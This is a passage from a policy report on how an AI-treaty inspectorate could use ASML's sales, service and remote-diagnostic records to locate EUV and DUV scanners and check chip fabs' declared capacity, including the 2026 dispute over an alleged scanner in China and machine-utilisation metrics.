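Later reports changed Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg reported that ASML gave its assurance to the Dutch government, but heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* says ASML gave it to the US government. DatacenterDynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* describes a device that ASML had reportedly installed, rather than an ability, while acknowledging that nobody had disclosed any details. Bloomberg's wording is more cautious than either, so it is the better source for an official who wants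 to use the claim.

### Three ways to disable a scanner

That wording leaves room for at least three mechanisms, and they would work under quite different conditions.

In an invasion, ASML might send a command to stop TSMC's scanners. Gerhardt's talk makes this plausible, since a path for commands exists, but the scanners would have to be online and the fab's server would have to let the command through. TSMC would presumably want its machines stopped, so its operators could approve a remote session or switch the scanners off themselves. If the invaders cut the connection first, ASML's command would not reach the scanners.

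*ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) and TNW both took Bloomberg to mean that ASML could shut the machines down with a software update. Withholding an update might also work if the scanner's software needs periodic renewal to keep running, as some licensed software does. ASML has never said that its software works this way. If it does, the machine would stop even with the remote connection cut, but only when the current renewal period ran out.

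ASML could also stop sending parts and people, which wouldn't require any hidden function in the machines. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but they gave no number of days or weeks. How long the machines kept running would depend on the fab's stock of parts and on what its own technicians can do. Bloomberg notes that customers such as TSMC already carry out some routine maintenance under joint service contracts.

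Bloomberg's phrase about forcing a shutoff remotely fits a command or an update better than an end to service. But the power to end service is the best documented of the three mechanisms, because it follows from the way the machines wear out. TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, had told CNN that a military invasion would leave its factory "non-operable", a remark that fits any of them.

### Does the power to disable imply the power to observe?

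A company's ability to switch off a scanner remotely is weak evidence that it can also watch the scanner work. A water company can close a valve in the street without knowing whether anyone in the house has a tap running.

How much ASML would learn by stopping a scanner depends on how it did so. It could end service or withhold an update without receiving any data from the machine. It would learn slightly more by sending a stop command, since it would normally want the scanner to confirm that it had stopped. But that confirmation would describe the scanner at one moment, while a capacity declaration covers months of production.

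Likewise, ASML could receive a scanner's logs every night without being able to stop the scanner remotely. Gerhardt's account of scheduled downloads and automated monitoring is therefore much better evidence of what ASML can observe than the kill-switch report is. For an inspectorate, the report is more relevant to enforcement, because a remote shutoff might be used to sanction a state that broke an agreement.

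The fab's control over access hardly matters in the invasion that Bloomberg describes, because TSMC and ASML want the same thing, but it matters in an inspection, because the fab may be cheating. If the invented fab wanted to hide its 60,000 extra passes, its administrators, who set the server's permissions, could let ASML see error logs but block anything that counts wafers. ASML would still receive data from all ten scanners every day and could repair them as usual, without learning how many wafers had gone through.

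## How an inspectorate could obtain the records

A fab can limit what data reaches ASML, and ASML can limit what reaches an inspectorate. ASML has not published its service contracts, but they almost certainly restrict what it may tell outsiders about a customer's machines. The information belongs to the fabs, so ASML can't decide on its own to share it. A buyer who knew how much idle capacity TSMC had could press it for a lower price, and Samsung or Intel, which ASML also serves, could use the same figure to plan how to compete with it.

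### Publication and consent

ASML could publish more than it does. Only its management would have to agree, and the company already breaks down its sales by region every quarter. A yearly count of working EUV scanners in each country would be immediately useful to an inspectorate. But ASML has so few customers that a national total can reveal roughly how many scanners a single company has. According to Baazil and Koc, Taiwan has more than a hundred EUV scanners. Nearly all of those must belong to TSMC. ASML would probably publish only broad totals, and it could stop at any time.

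Written consent could give the inspectorate much more. Each fab could sign a waiver, attached to the state's capacity declaration, instructing ASML to hand over the fab's service files and remote data. ASML would have to agree to do the work. A contract manufacturer might also need permission from the chip designers it works for if the records name their products. The EU's Data Act may help with fabs in the EU. Since September 2025 it has given users of connected machines the right to have the machines' data sent to a third party of their choice, although the maker can resist to protect its trade secrets.

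A waiver deals with the confidentiality problem, but a dishonest state would draft it narrowly. If it covers only the serial numbers in the declaration, it does not free ASML to disclose an undeclared scanner in the same building. The inspectorate should therefore ask for a waiver that covers every ASML machine at the site and every one the chipmaker owns elsewhere. Even that waiver would not cover a secret fab run by a different company.

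### What the Dutch government could demand or ask for

The Dutch parliament could require ASML to report the location, servicing, upgrades and removal of its scanners, though the law would have to comply with EU trade rules. EU export-control law already requires exporters to keep records of controlled shipments for at least five years and show them to the authorities on request. The new law could extend this duty to the whole life of a machine. It would also give ASML a defence against trade-secrets claims in European courts, because the EU's trade-secrets directive treats a disclosure as lawful when national law requires it.

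A Dutch law would have less effect abroad. Parliament could order ASML's head office to hand over what it holds, but it couldn't order a fab in Taiwan to keep its remote connection open. It also couldn't demand Nikon's records in Japan. Customers would have a reason to share less with ASML, because the Dutch state would have gained permanent access to information about their factories without asking them.

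Dutch customs already sees what ASML ships from the Netherlands and handles export licence applications, which normally name the end user. It would not see spare parts shipped from an Asian warehouse to an Asian fab, or any data sent by scanners. Customs officers also have a legal duty of secrecy, so the Netherlands would need a legal basis for passing this information to an international body.

The Dutch intelligence services could approach ASML more quickly and more quietly. Dutch law lets them ask anyone for information, and a company can generally refuse. If ASML agreed, they might obtain service reports or an engineer's impressions of a site. But an inspectorate could make little public use of this information. A state accused of hiding a scanner would demand to see the evidence, and showing it would reveal that ASML had informed on a customer.

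### The laws of the places where the fabs stand

ASML's engineers and many of its records are in countries that restrict what information may leave. Taiwan's National Security Act punishes people who pass trade secrets in "national core key technologies" to foreign powers without permission, and the government's list includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. South Korea requires companies to notify the government or obtain its approval before they export national core technologies, which include several kinds of advanced chip production. China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. China also requires a security assessment for exports of data it classes as important.

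It is uncertain whether these laws would cover scanner records, and the answer probably depends on the record. A machine's serial number and delivery address come from ASML's own sales files in Veldhoven and reveal nothing about how to make a chip. The laws are much more likely to cover a log generated by a scanner inside a fab in China, particularly if it contains recipe names. It is also unclear whether a treaty inspectorate would count as a foreign law-enforcement body, so an ASML employee in Shanghai would be unwise to hand over records before that is settled.

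China added another risk in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, mentions new decrees under which a foreign firm could face severe punishment if it broke a contract to obey another country's sanctions. The article doesn't name the decrees or explain how they define a sanction. If the Netherlands ordered ASML to stop servicing any fab that refused to share its records, ASML might have to break either Dutch or Chinese law. A request made with the fab's consent would carry much less risk, since ASML would not be breaking a contract.

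### A duty written into a treaty

A treaty could remove many of these conflicts if the states with the fabs joined it. They would agree to let suppliers report, change their laws where necessary, and treat the inspectorate as an authorised recipient. The supplier states would then require their companies to report. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, with each government collecting declarations from its chemical firms and sending them to the treaty's organisation in The Hague.

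Nuclear safeguards also provide a precedent for reports on equipment. Under the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's nuclear safeguards agreement, the state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) every quarter what listed nuclear equipment it has exported and where it is meant to be used. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. Negotiators could apply the same rules to scanners and add a duty to report installation, service, upgrades and removal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an unwritten annex on monitoring methods, where these rules would fit naturally.

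This route could deliver the most, but it also needs the most signatures. The Netherlands and Japan would have to accept duties for their companies, and the United States, South Korea and China for the fabs on their territory. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and probably could not join the agreement in the ordinary way, although the IAEA has inspected its nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement involving the United States. If China did not join, its data laws and decrees would still apply to ASML there, and China is where an inspectorate would most want the records.

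### What chipmakers gave Washington in 2021

Governments have already asked for this kind of data, with mixed results. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security invited chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers to answer 26 questions in its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). Half were for producers. The bureau asked them which generations of chip they could make, how much they sold, how much stock they held and whether they had spare capacity. For products with the largest backlogs, it also asked for the three biggest customers and each one's share of sales. It did not ask for wafer starts or a list of machines.

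Answering was voluntary, but according to the Taipei Times (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the industry that the White House might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over companies, if companies did not respond. Some people in Taiwan and South Korea worried about trade secrets. Shen's *US demand for chip supply data from TSMC, Samsung, Apple, others* reported that industry watchers in China worried that Washington would use the answers to target its sanctions. A source in a Reuters report, quoted by eeNews Analog, worried that if all the data leaked, clients would find it very easy to choose one chipmaker over another.

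The chipmakers answered but left out the most sensitive information. TSMC said it had disclosed no confidential information about its customers. Its submission reportedly included a sales forecast similar to one it had given investors the month before. Samsung consulted the Commerce Department and then withheld customer information "due to contractual obligations", according to BNN Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*. Asia Business Daily reports that Samsung also left out its inventory volumes and marked everything it submitted as confidential.

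Asia Business Daily reported that the Department had made this easier by accepting sales grouped by industry, such as cars or phones, instead of customers' names. Samsung and SK Hynix both grouped their sales this way, according to Daum's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information*.

In *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022), the US Department of Commerce reported more than 150 responses and praised their quality, but said some companies had answered less completely than their peers. The Department published medians and a list of the chip types in shortest supply. Buyers' typical stock of hard-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days to less than five. It concluded that the main bottleneck was wafer production capacity. But for the share of capacity in use, the figure most relevant to an inspectorate, it cited a report by the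 Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body. The published information was enough for managing a shortage but would not help an inspectorate check a particular fab.

### What equipment makers gave Congress

The second precedent is closer to ASML. In November 2024 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to ASML and four other makers of chip-making equipment. The questions in its *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024) were much more specific than those of 2021. Three months later, in *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (2025), the committee publicly rebuked one of the American firms for missing agreed deadlines.

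All five companies eventually cooperated. The House Select Committee on the CCP published its findings in October 2025 in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The next table shows some of the committee's questions alongside what it made public. "Restricted" companies are those on any of three US government lists, and their known affiliates.

| What the committee asked for | What it published |
|---|---|
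| Yearly shipments to China, by model | China's share of ASML's unit sales by class of machine; for immersion DUV, 26 percent in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024 |
| The 30 largest customers in China | The names of five restricted companies that appeared on all five makers' lists, and of some other customers |
| Applications for US export licences, with end users | Totals for two unnamed makers, and a few end users from ASML's applications |
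| Revenue from restricted Chinese companies | Totals for some makers, including $2.98 billion for ASML in 2024 from companies already restricted at the time of sale |

The committee evidently received more than it printed, since it repeatedly cites documents in its own files. Outsiders can't check those documents, and the committee didn't claim to have verified them, writing that its findings assume "the accuracy of the material provided". The answers did not always match. Applied Materials, another American maker, used an earlier cut-off date for restricted companies and left out their affiliates, so the committee had to exclude it from some comparisons. An inspectorate could avoid this by setting its definitions before it asks for information.

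Even so, the committee obtained customers' names, which the chipmakers had withheld in 2021, and sales by machine model, which the 2021 request had not covered. It may have succeeded partly because it asked for sales, which the equipment makers have in their own records. The committee didn't ask for data on how customers run their machines, which would have been harder to get.

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends that US authorities require chip equipment makers to carry out routine inspections in Chinese fabs, to verify that their machines make only permitted chips. An ASML engineer visiting a fab to replace a part would then also have to check on the customer.

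### The allegation that ASML offered to inform on China

A month after the committee's report, Baazil and Koc's book alleged that ASML had offered to be "Washington's eyes and ears in China", according to Tom's Hardware, which relied on the news site NL Times. In January 2023, the Netherlands had agreed with the United States to restrict exports of DUV machines. ASML then allegedly sold China more of them than an informal understanding allowed. Washington wanted the company to regain its trust, and ASML reportedly made the offer in response.

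Baazil and Koc say they interviewed more than a hundred unnamed people inside the companies and governments involved, and that ASML did not cooperate with the book. ASML denied the allegation in a statement on 20 November 2025, calling any reference to such an offer "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It said it had warned Baazil and Koc in writing before publication and reserved the right to take further action. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and ASML would have strong reasons to deny the offer whether or not it made one.

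The allegation can harm ASML even if it is false, because it threatens the neutrality mentioned in the headline of DIGITIMES's commentary *ASML hit by explosive spy allegations, testing limits of semiconductor neutrality*. ASML can work inside competing fabs in rival countries because its customers believe it is there to fix machines. A fab manager who stops believing this can, without proof, remove permissions on the remote server, have engineers escorted, or train the fab's own technicians to take over. ASML would then lose service work and perhaps future sales in a country that provided 36 percent of its sales revenue in 2024, according to the House committee. It would also learn less about the machines that remained.

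That makes secrecy a poor basis for an inspectorate's access. If ASML secretly passed on records and a customer found out, other fabs would have reason to close their connections too, including fabs with nothing to hide. Under an open duty that applied to every supplier and fab, customers would at least know in advance what ASML would report. ASML's present position is less clear, because it told Nieuwsuur that it never shares information about its customers, yet the House committee received data on ASML's Chinese sales and its largest customers in China.

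### Raw records or a yes-or-no answer

An inspectorate could reduce the harm by asking for less. In 2021 Commerce did without customers' names and still learned which industries were short of chips. An inspectorate could go further by letting ASML keep the files and asking only a narrow question, such as whether ASML has serviced any EUV scanners at a site beyond those on the declared list. A "yes" would reveal an undeclared scanner without disclosing a fault log, a recipe or a customer's name.

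The inspectorate could also have ASML answer specific questions from its records instead of handing them over. This would be easier to write into a waiver or a treaty, and a leak would do less damage. But the inspectorate would have to trust ASML to search properly and answer honestly, and it would still need to check whether the records were genuine. With the raw records, its own staff could notice something nobody had thought to ask about, such as a parts order for a machine that had supposedly left the country.

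Narrow questions also need careful wording. An inspector might ask whether ASML's records show more than 600,000 EUV passes last month at the invented fab, which actually made 660,000. If the records cover only eight of the ten scanners, and the work is spread evenly, they show 528,000 passes. ASML would truthfully answer "no", and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the declaration was accurate. ASML should therefore have to state how many scanners its answer covers, and be allowed to reply that it can't tell.

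An inspector can work out the figure that yes-or-no questions are meant to protect by asking enough of them. If the inspector knows that the true number of passes lies between 600,000 and 700,000, seven questions with well-chosen thresholds are enough to find it to within 1,000. The parties would need to limit how often the inspectorate could ask about the same month, or fabs would object to the questions almost as strongly as to handing over the files.

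As a middle course, an AI inspectorate could read ASML's records in Veldhoven, under supervision and without making copies, whenever a narrow answer gave it reason to look further. Nuclear inspectors already do something similar when a state asks the IAEA to study particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises instead of taking it away. Because a foreign inspector might read about the fabs' machines, this too would require the fabs' consent or a treaty.

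## Checking where the scanners are

ASML's files should be most useful for checking the first two lines of the model declaration, which list the sites and the scanners. The files got an unplanned test in 2026, when the US government told ASML that one of its EUV machines might be in China.

### The accusation and the answer

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised concerns about an EUV scanner in China with senior ASML executives in a series of meetings. According to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), he told them Washington believed one could be operating there. That would be a serious breach of export controls, which have barred EUV scanners from China from the start.

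ASML rejected the suggestion the same day, saying it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

ASML also had a count. Bloomberg described an internal presentation, titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", that lists 314 EUV scanners in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China*, a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, gives two more claims from the presentation. ASML can detect interruptions, abnormal activity and connection problems, and customers can't dismantle, transport and reinstall a scanner without its direct help. ASML has told American officials that it knows the exact location of all 340 machines, according to The Economist's *Has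 China obtained the world’s most important machine?*

The US government has published no evidence. The Commerce Department didn't answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether it had any proof. Senior officials anonymously made a somewhat different accusation, that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, including special systems for transporting the machines. They declined to show their evidence because it was sensitive. Some people briefed on Lutnick's claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Gore-Langton adds that the US had aired such suspicions before without backing them up.

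The Dutch government said it took such claims seriously, but on 2 July Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told The Economist that it was not investigating the allegation. He had met Lutnick in Washington on 23 June, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. The article says the visit was about the MATCH Act, a US bill that would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines to China, and doesn't mention the missing scanner. A one-page note from Sjoerdsma's civil servants, Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes Bloomberg's article as sharing rumours.

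In his reply to parliament on 10 July, Sjoerdsma wrote that the authorities act when enforcement gives them cause, and that they had no such cause at the time. He would not say whether the US government had shared any information. The reply is weak support for ASML's count, because nothing in it suggests that any Dutch official had checked the count.

Little had changed publicly by December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that "there is no leakage", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. But he was defending European export controls in general against the MATCH Act.

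ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, then told an interviewer that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running. 驱动之家's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, still gives the figures of 314 and 26, which were already half a year old. ASML had probably delivered two dozen or more scanners since. According to the report's headline, ASML thoroughly checked all 314 machines, but the article describes no such check.

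An inspectorate could be in much the same position, with a secret tip from one government and a denial from the company that holds the records. It would need a way to test the denial.

### Rebuilding the count from sales

ASML's annual reports give the number of EUV scanners it sells each year, so anyone can check whether 340 is a plausible total.

| Year | EUV scanners booked as sold | Running total |
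|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11 | 11 |
| 2018 | 18 | 29 |
| 2019 | 26 | 55 |
| 2020 | 31 | 86 |
| 2021 | 42 | 128 |
| 2022 | 40 | 168 |
| 2023 | 53 | 221 |
| 2024 | 44 | 265 |
| 2025 | 48 | 313 |

The sum of 313 is close to the 314 machines in operation only by coincidence. It includes any machines that have since retired, and it leaves out those sold before 2017 or after 2025. ASML had delivered about 20 EUV machines by the end of 2016, counting test models. If it kept to its 2025 pace of four a month, it sold about 20 more between January and May 2026. Adding both groups to the sum gives about 353, or about 333 without the early machines.

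ASML's figure of 340 falls between the two, so the public record supports it to within about a dozen machines. That margin is reassuring about the total but too wide to settle a dispute over a single scanner.

Part of the uncertainty arises because ASML sometimes books a scanner's sale well after shipping it. ASML normally tests a machine in Veldhoven and books the sale when it ships, before the acceptance tests at the customer's fab. When demand was very high, it skipped some of the factory tests to deliver sooner, and could then book the sale only after the customer had accepted the machine on site. In 2022 it shipped more than 50 EUV scanners but booked sales of only 40. An inspector relying on that year's sales would have missed at least ten machines that were already in fabs or on their way.

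These delays don't accumulate over the years. A scanner shipped in 2022 and booked in 2023 appears once in the sum, so only the machines awaiting acceptance on the day of the count are missing. Other differences could last longer. ASML may count machines it keeps for its own research and has never sold. If it bought back a scanner and resold it, the sales figures might count it twice. The date of the count also matters, since a presentation prepared in March would show about ten fewer machines than one prepared in June.

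An inspector with access to ASML's files should compare lists of scanners rather than totals, because errors that might cancel out in a total would still show up in a list. For each serial number, ASML would give the shipping date, the acceptance date, the present address and the last contact with the machine. The inspector could then match the list against Dutch export licences and the fabs' declarations.

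Records from Zeiss of Germany would provide a further check, because it is the only company that makes the mirrors for EUV scanners. Suppose Zeiss had delivered 350 sets and ASML could account for 340 scanners and six spare sets. The inspector would ask where the other four sets had gone. This check would also catch a scanner that ASML had built but left off its list.

### What a lost connection reveals

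A shipping record shows where a machine went when it was new. ASML relies partly on the remote connection to confirm that it is still there. ASML would probably notice if a scanner stopped sending data, but it couldn't tell from the lost connection alone whether the scanner was being transported, had been dismantled, or was still in place with a broken cable.

Ordinary faults could also set off a lot of alarms. If each of the 314 working scanners lost its connection once a year, through a power cut or work on the fab's network, ASML would have to explain almost one alarm a day. An inspector could dismiss most of them based on how long the connection was down. Taking an EUV scanner apart, transporting it and getting it working again takes months, so a connection that returns after a weekend doesn't suggest that the scanner was moved. The inspectorate could ask ASML to report only disconnections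 of more than, say, two weeks, along with what it did to find the cause.

A working connection is good but not conclusive evidence of a scanner's location. The data pass through a server at the fab, so ASML knows only that the scanner can reach that server. An owner who moved the scanner might send its data back to the old server over a private line. But when the scanner next needed a repair, ASML's engineers would arrive at the old building and find the scanner gone. To avoid this, the owner would have to stop calling ASML, and a busy EUV scanner that never needed ASML's service would look suspicious.

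Together, the service file and the connection are therefore much better evidence of a scanner's location than either is alone. If a scanner sends data every day and an engineer has recently worked on it at the declared address, an inspector has little reason to doubt that it is there. ASML could give the inspectorate the date of each machine's last service visit without disclosing anything about the fab's production.

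### The 26 machines that send nothing

Service records and remote diagnostics don't help much with retired scanners, which make up almost 8 percent of the total. Nobody repairs these machines, and they send no data without power, so an inspector would have to rely on paperwork to locate them. ASML says it knows where they are, but it hasn't explained publicly how it knows or what condition they are in.

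The owner of a scanner described as "decommissioned" might have scrapped it, stored it in a warehouse, returned it to ASML or kept it for spare parts. Specialists might be able to restore a stored scanner to print wafers again, which they couldn't do with a scrapped one. Besides the 26 addresses, an inspectorate should therefore ask for the date of each machine's last exposure, its present owner and the location of its main modules, with proof of destruction for any modules that had been destroyed.

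Most of the 26 are probably early models, which were slow and often out of service. Reviving them would add little to a fab's output, but they could be much more valuable to engineers who want to learn how an EUV scanner works. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese project to build one had salvaged parts from older ASML equipment, though it did not report that any came from a retired EUV scanner.

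Only 26 machines are in storage, so inspectors could see every one. This would take at most 26 visits, fewer if some machines share a warehouse, and would replace the weakest part of ASML's count with direct observation. Inspectors could also seal the machines, as nuclear inspectors do with equipment that is out of use, and return occasionally to check that the seals are intact.

### Parts without a machine

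The anonymous officials' accusation concerned equipment associated with EUV, so a count of complete scanners isn't enough to rebut it. ASML's public denial covers parts, but its wording leaves some gaps.

ASML's denial covers only what ASML itself shipped to China. Some experts told The Economist that EUV-related components could have arrived another way, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The denial also covers only things specially designed for use "in" an EUV machine. That arguably leaves out a frame for transporting the machine, and a part that fits both EUV and DUV scanners. ASML may well have meant to deny shipping the transport equipment too, and Gore-Langton reads the denial that way, but an inspector would still ask for a statement that names this equipment.

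ASML also says that, inside customers' fabs, its own engineers handle the components it ships. That would make it hard to divert a new part, but old parts need the same control. Instead of returning a broken module, a fab might report it as scrapped and sell it. To catch this, the inspectorate's list would have to include serial numbers, and ASML would have to update it after every exchange. Nobody could do this for every component, so the list would cover only the main modules, such as the light source, the mirrors and the stages that carry the wafers.

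Missing parts matter less to a capacity declaration than a missing scanner. SoylentNews calls it impossible to build an EUV scanner from spare or scrap parts, but parts could help a country develop its own machine. According to Reuters, a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The Chinese government reportedly wants it to make working chips by 2028, but most of the industry experts The Economist consulted consider that unrealistic and think a fully functional machine could be a decade away.

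If the project succeeds, China will have EUV scanners that ASML did not build. ASML would have no serial number, connection or service file for them, and the inspectorate would have to find them by other means.

### Moving 180 tonnes

ASML's most persuasive argument is that it would be close to impossible to move an EUV scanner, let alone run one, without the company knowing. A scanner is about the size of a school bus, weighs 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds few of them. SoylentNews adds that the machines travel only by air, so nobody could intercept one without causing an international scandal.

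The point about planes applies to a theft on the way from Veldhoven to the customer, but an owner moving a scanner within its own country could use lorries and would not have to go through customs. Under an AI agreement, such a move might be more tempting than smuggling. For example, a state could move one of its ten declared scanners to a secret site and say that it had been scrapped.

A more general obstacle is that specialists would have to realign the machine wherever it went. But not all of them work for ASML. The company told The Economist that it can't control where former employees work, though confidentiality agreements bind them. A team of former employees might be able to reassemble a scanner, but keeping it in production would be harder because they would need a steady supply of parts that only ASML and its suppliers make.

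An owner has to realign the scanner and keep it supplied to print wafers for years, but not to take it apart and copy it. ASML's argument is therefore stronger against a secret fab, which would worry an AI inspectorate most, than against the theft of a machine for study.

It also weighs against Lutnick's claim in its original form. Only a handful of companies own EUV scanners, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron. A complete scanner in China would have to be missing from one of their fabs or from ASML's own stock, and somebody there would have had to keep quiet about it. The Economist reports that many industry experts consider the shipment of an entire machine highly unlikely, and nothing made public since gives a reason to disagree. There is much less evidence either way about parts.

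An inspectorate could reduce the remaining doubt by sending people to look at the scanners. To be sure of detecting even one missing machine, inspectors would have to check all 340, because a random sample of half would have an even chance of overlooking the gap. This would be a large job, but the working scanners stand at no more than a few dozen sites. At each site, inspectors would compare serial numbers with ASML's list and check that the machines were complete.

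### Why DUV scanners are harder to trace

Everything that makes EUV scanners easy to count is weaker for DUV. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, of which 44 were EUV and another 38 were used machines. ASML itself therefore resold more machines that year than the total number of EUV machines ever retired.

Even a small error rate creates a lot of work when the fleet is large. Suppose ASML has the right address for 98 percent of its machines. About seven of 340 EUV scanners would not be at their recorded address, and inspectors could look for each of them. The same error rate would leave 100 of 5,000 DUV machines to find, scattered over many more fabs and warehouses.

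DUV scanners also last long enough to have several owners. A chipmaker that no longer needs one can sell it back to ASML, to another chipmaker or to a dealer. ASML's records should cover the resales it handles itself, but they can contain much less about private sales. A dealer might buy a scanner in South Korea, store it for a year and sell it to a fab in another Asian country, where an independent firm installs it. Dutch customs would see none of this, and ASML's file might still give the Korean address.

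The new owner may never contact ASML. If it runs an old process that tolerates a less precise machine, it can use independent technicians and second-hand parts. It has no reason to pay for a remote connection. It might have bought the scanner only to strip it for parts, in which case the machine no longer exists, although nobody has reported it scrapped.

Resale already makes the machines in China harder to count. *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026), a Russian news article, describes a Washington think tank's estimate that Chinese fabs have 343 ASML immersion scanners. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines, possibly the same one. The think tank also points out that NXT:1980Di scanners are available second-hand. A count based on ASML's sales to China would miss any machine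 that a Chinese fab bought from a previous owner elsewhere.

An inspectorate could leave out most of the DUV fleet and concentrate on immersion scanners, because older types that work without immersion can't print the finest layers of an AI chip. There are still well over a thousand immersion scanners, but the fabs that use them for advanced chips need precise alignment and quick repairs, so they have a reason to stay in contact with ASML. The records are therefore likely to be best for the machines that matter most, except where export rules or a state's own policy have pushed ASML out.

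The parties could also require owners to report every sale of a scanner, as car owners must do when they sell a car. The seller, the buyer and any dealer would each tell the inspectorate the scanner's serial number and new address, and ASML would supply parts only for registered scanners. An owner who relied entirely on second-hand parts could still keep a scanner off the register.

### A sensor that notices a move

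Makers of high-precision machine tools have a similar problem. Their tools can shape parts for nuclear centrifuges and missiles, so governments control their export, and makers worry about resale to a forbidden buyer. Some makers build in a sensor that locks the tool if someone moves it. The owner then has to ask the maker to unlock it, and the maker can first check where the tool is and who has it.

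ASML has not said whether its scanners have anything similar. A small battery-powered recorder fixed to the frame would cover two of the gaps described above. It would keep working when the scanner was off the network, and it could stay on a retired machine in a warehouse. It would also be useful for DUV scanners, as long as every new owner kept it in place.

The sensor would need careful adjustment to distinguish moving the scanner to another site from the shaking caused by maintenance or by earthquakes, which are frequent in Taiwan and Japan. Locking the scanner after a false alarm would cause expensive downtime, so an inspectorate would probably prefer a sensor that only records movement. On their next visit, inspectors could see from the record that the scanner had moved on a certain day, but not where it had been. The record also wouldn't show whether somebody had removed a module while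 the frame stayed in place.

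## Checking how heavily the scanners run

A scanner at its declared address might print wafers all day or hardly at all, so the third and fourth lines of the model declaration give running hours and exposure passes. An inspector can estimate the passes from the scanners' speed and working time, or look for a direct count. The estimate is easier to get, but a small error can hide a lot of production.

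### Six states and one formula

SEMI published a standard called E10 in 1986 to give fabs and equipment makers a common language for machine time. The current version, according to SEMI's summary, divides that time into six states that can't overlap:

- **Productive:** the machine is processing wafers for production.
- **Standby:** it is fit to run but has no work.
- **Engineering:** it is fit to run, but engineers are using it for experiments.
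- **Scheduled downtime:** it is out of action for planned work.
- **Unscheduled downtime:** it has failed.
- **Non-scheduled time:** the fab has taken it off the schedule, for example during a factory shutdown.

Throughput is the number of wafers a scanner exposes per hour while it is productive. Availability is the share of all hours in which the scanner is in one of the first three states. Utilisation is the productive share of those available hours. Together they give the number of passes:

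exposure passes = Σ (wafers per hour × hours × availability × utilisation)

Σ means that the inspector multiplies the terms for each scanner and adds up the results. Hours times availability times utilisation equals productive hours, so an inspector with a reliable figure for productive hours needs neither percentage. The formula leaves out wafers that engineers expose in experiments. A declaration should list these separately, because they are real passes that don't lead to products.

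### Four ways to calculate availability

In *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*, Robinson sets out four ways to calculate availability. They differ in whether they count engineering time as available and whether they include non-scheduled time in the total. Robinson writes for INFICON, which sells software to fabs, and drew on discussions with its customers.

The next table applies all four to one scanner at the invented fab. In a 720-hour month, the scanner is productive for 480 hours, on standby for 80, in engineering use for 40, down for 90 and non-scheduled for 30. E79 is a related SEMI standard on productivity.

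| Robinson's name for the measure | Hours that count as available | Total hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E79 availability | 600, including engineering | 720 | 83% |
| Operational availability | 600, including engineering | 690, without non-scheduled time | 87% |
| Operational manufacturing | 560, without engineering | 690, without non-scheduled time | 81% |
| E79 manufacturing | 560, without engineering | 720 | 78% |

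A fab could honestly report any of these, and the highest is almost 12 percent above the lowest.

Fabs also differ in how they classify machine time. Robinson describes fabs that take a working machine out of production in slow periods, sometimes for only a few days, and record the time as non-scheduled. Some also record time as non-scheduled when part of a machine is broken but production needs the rest too much to stop it for repair, so that the maintenance team isn't blamed.

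A supplier may use yet another measure, such as the "supplier-dependent uptime" in SEMI's standard, which presumably disregards stops that the fab causes. If ASML's contracts use it, ASML's figure for a scanner could be higher than the fab's even if both are correct. An inspector should therefore ask for the hours in each of the six states and calculate the percentage from them.

### Rated speed and actual output

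Throughput is also hard to judge, because a scanner's rating is measured in a test. ASML (2026) raised the rating of the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour early in the year. Faster models are coming, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

| Scanner | Rated wafers per hour |
|---|---|
| NXE:3800E, the current standard EUV model | 230 |
| NXE:3800F, due in small numbers in 2027 | 260 |
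| Standard EUV, planned for 2031 | 330 |
| EXE:5200B, the latest EUV model, with a larger numerical aperture | 175 |
| Recent immersion DUV models | Roughly 275 to 300 |
| Main immersion DUV models shipped in 2027 | 330 |

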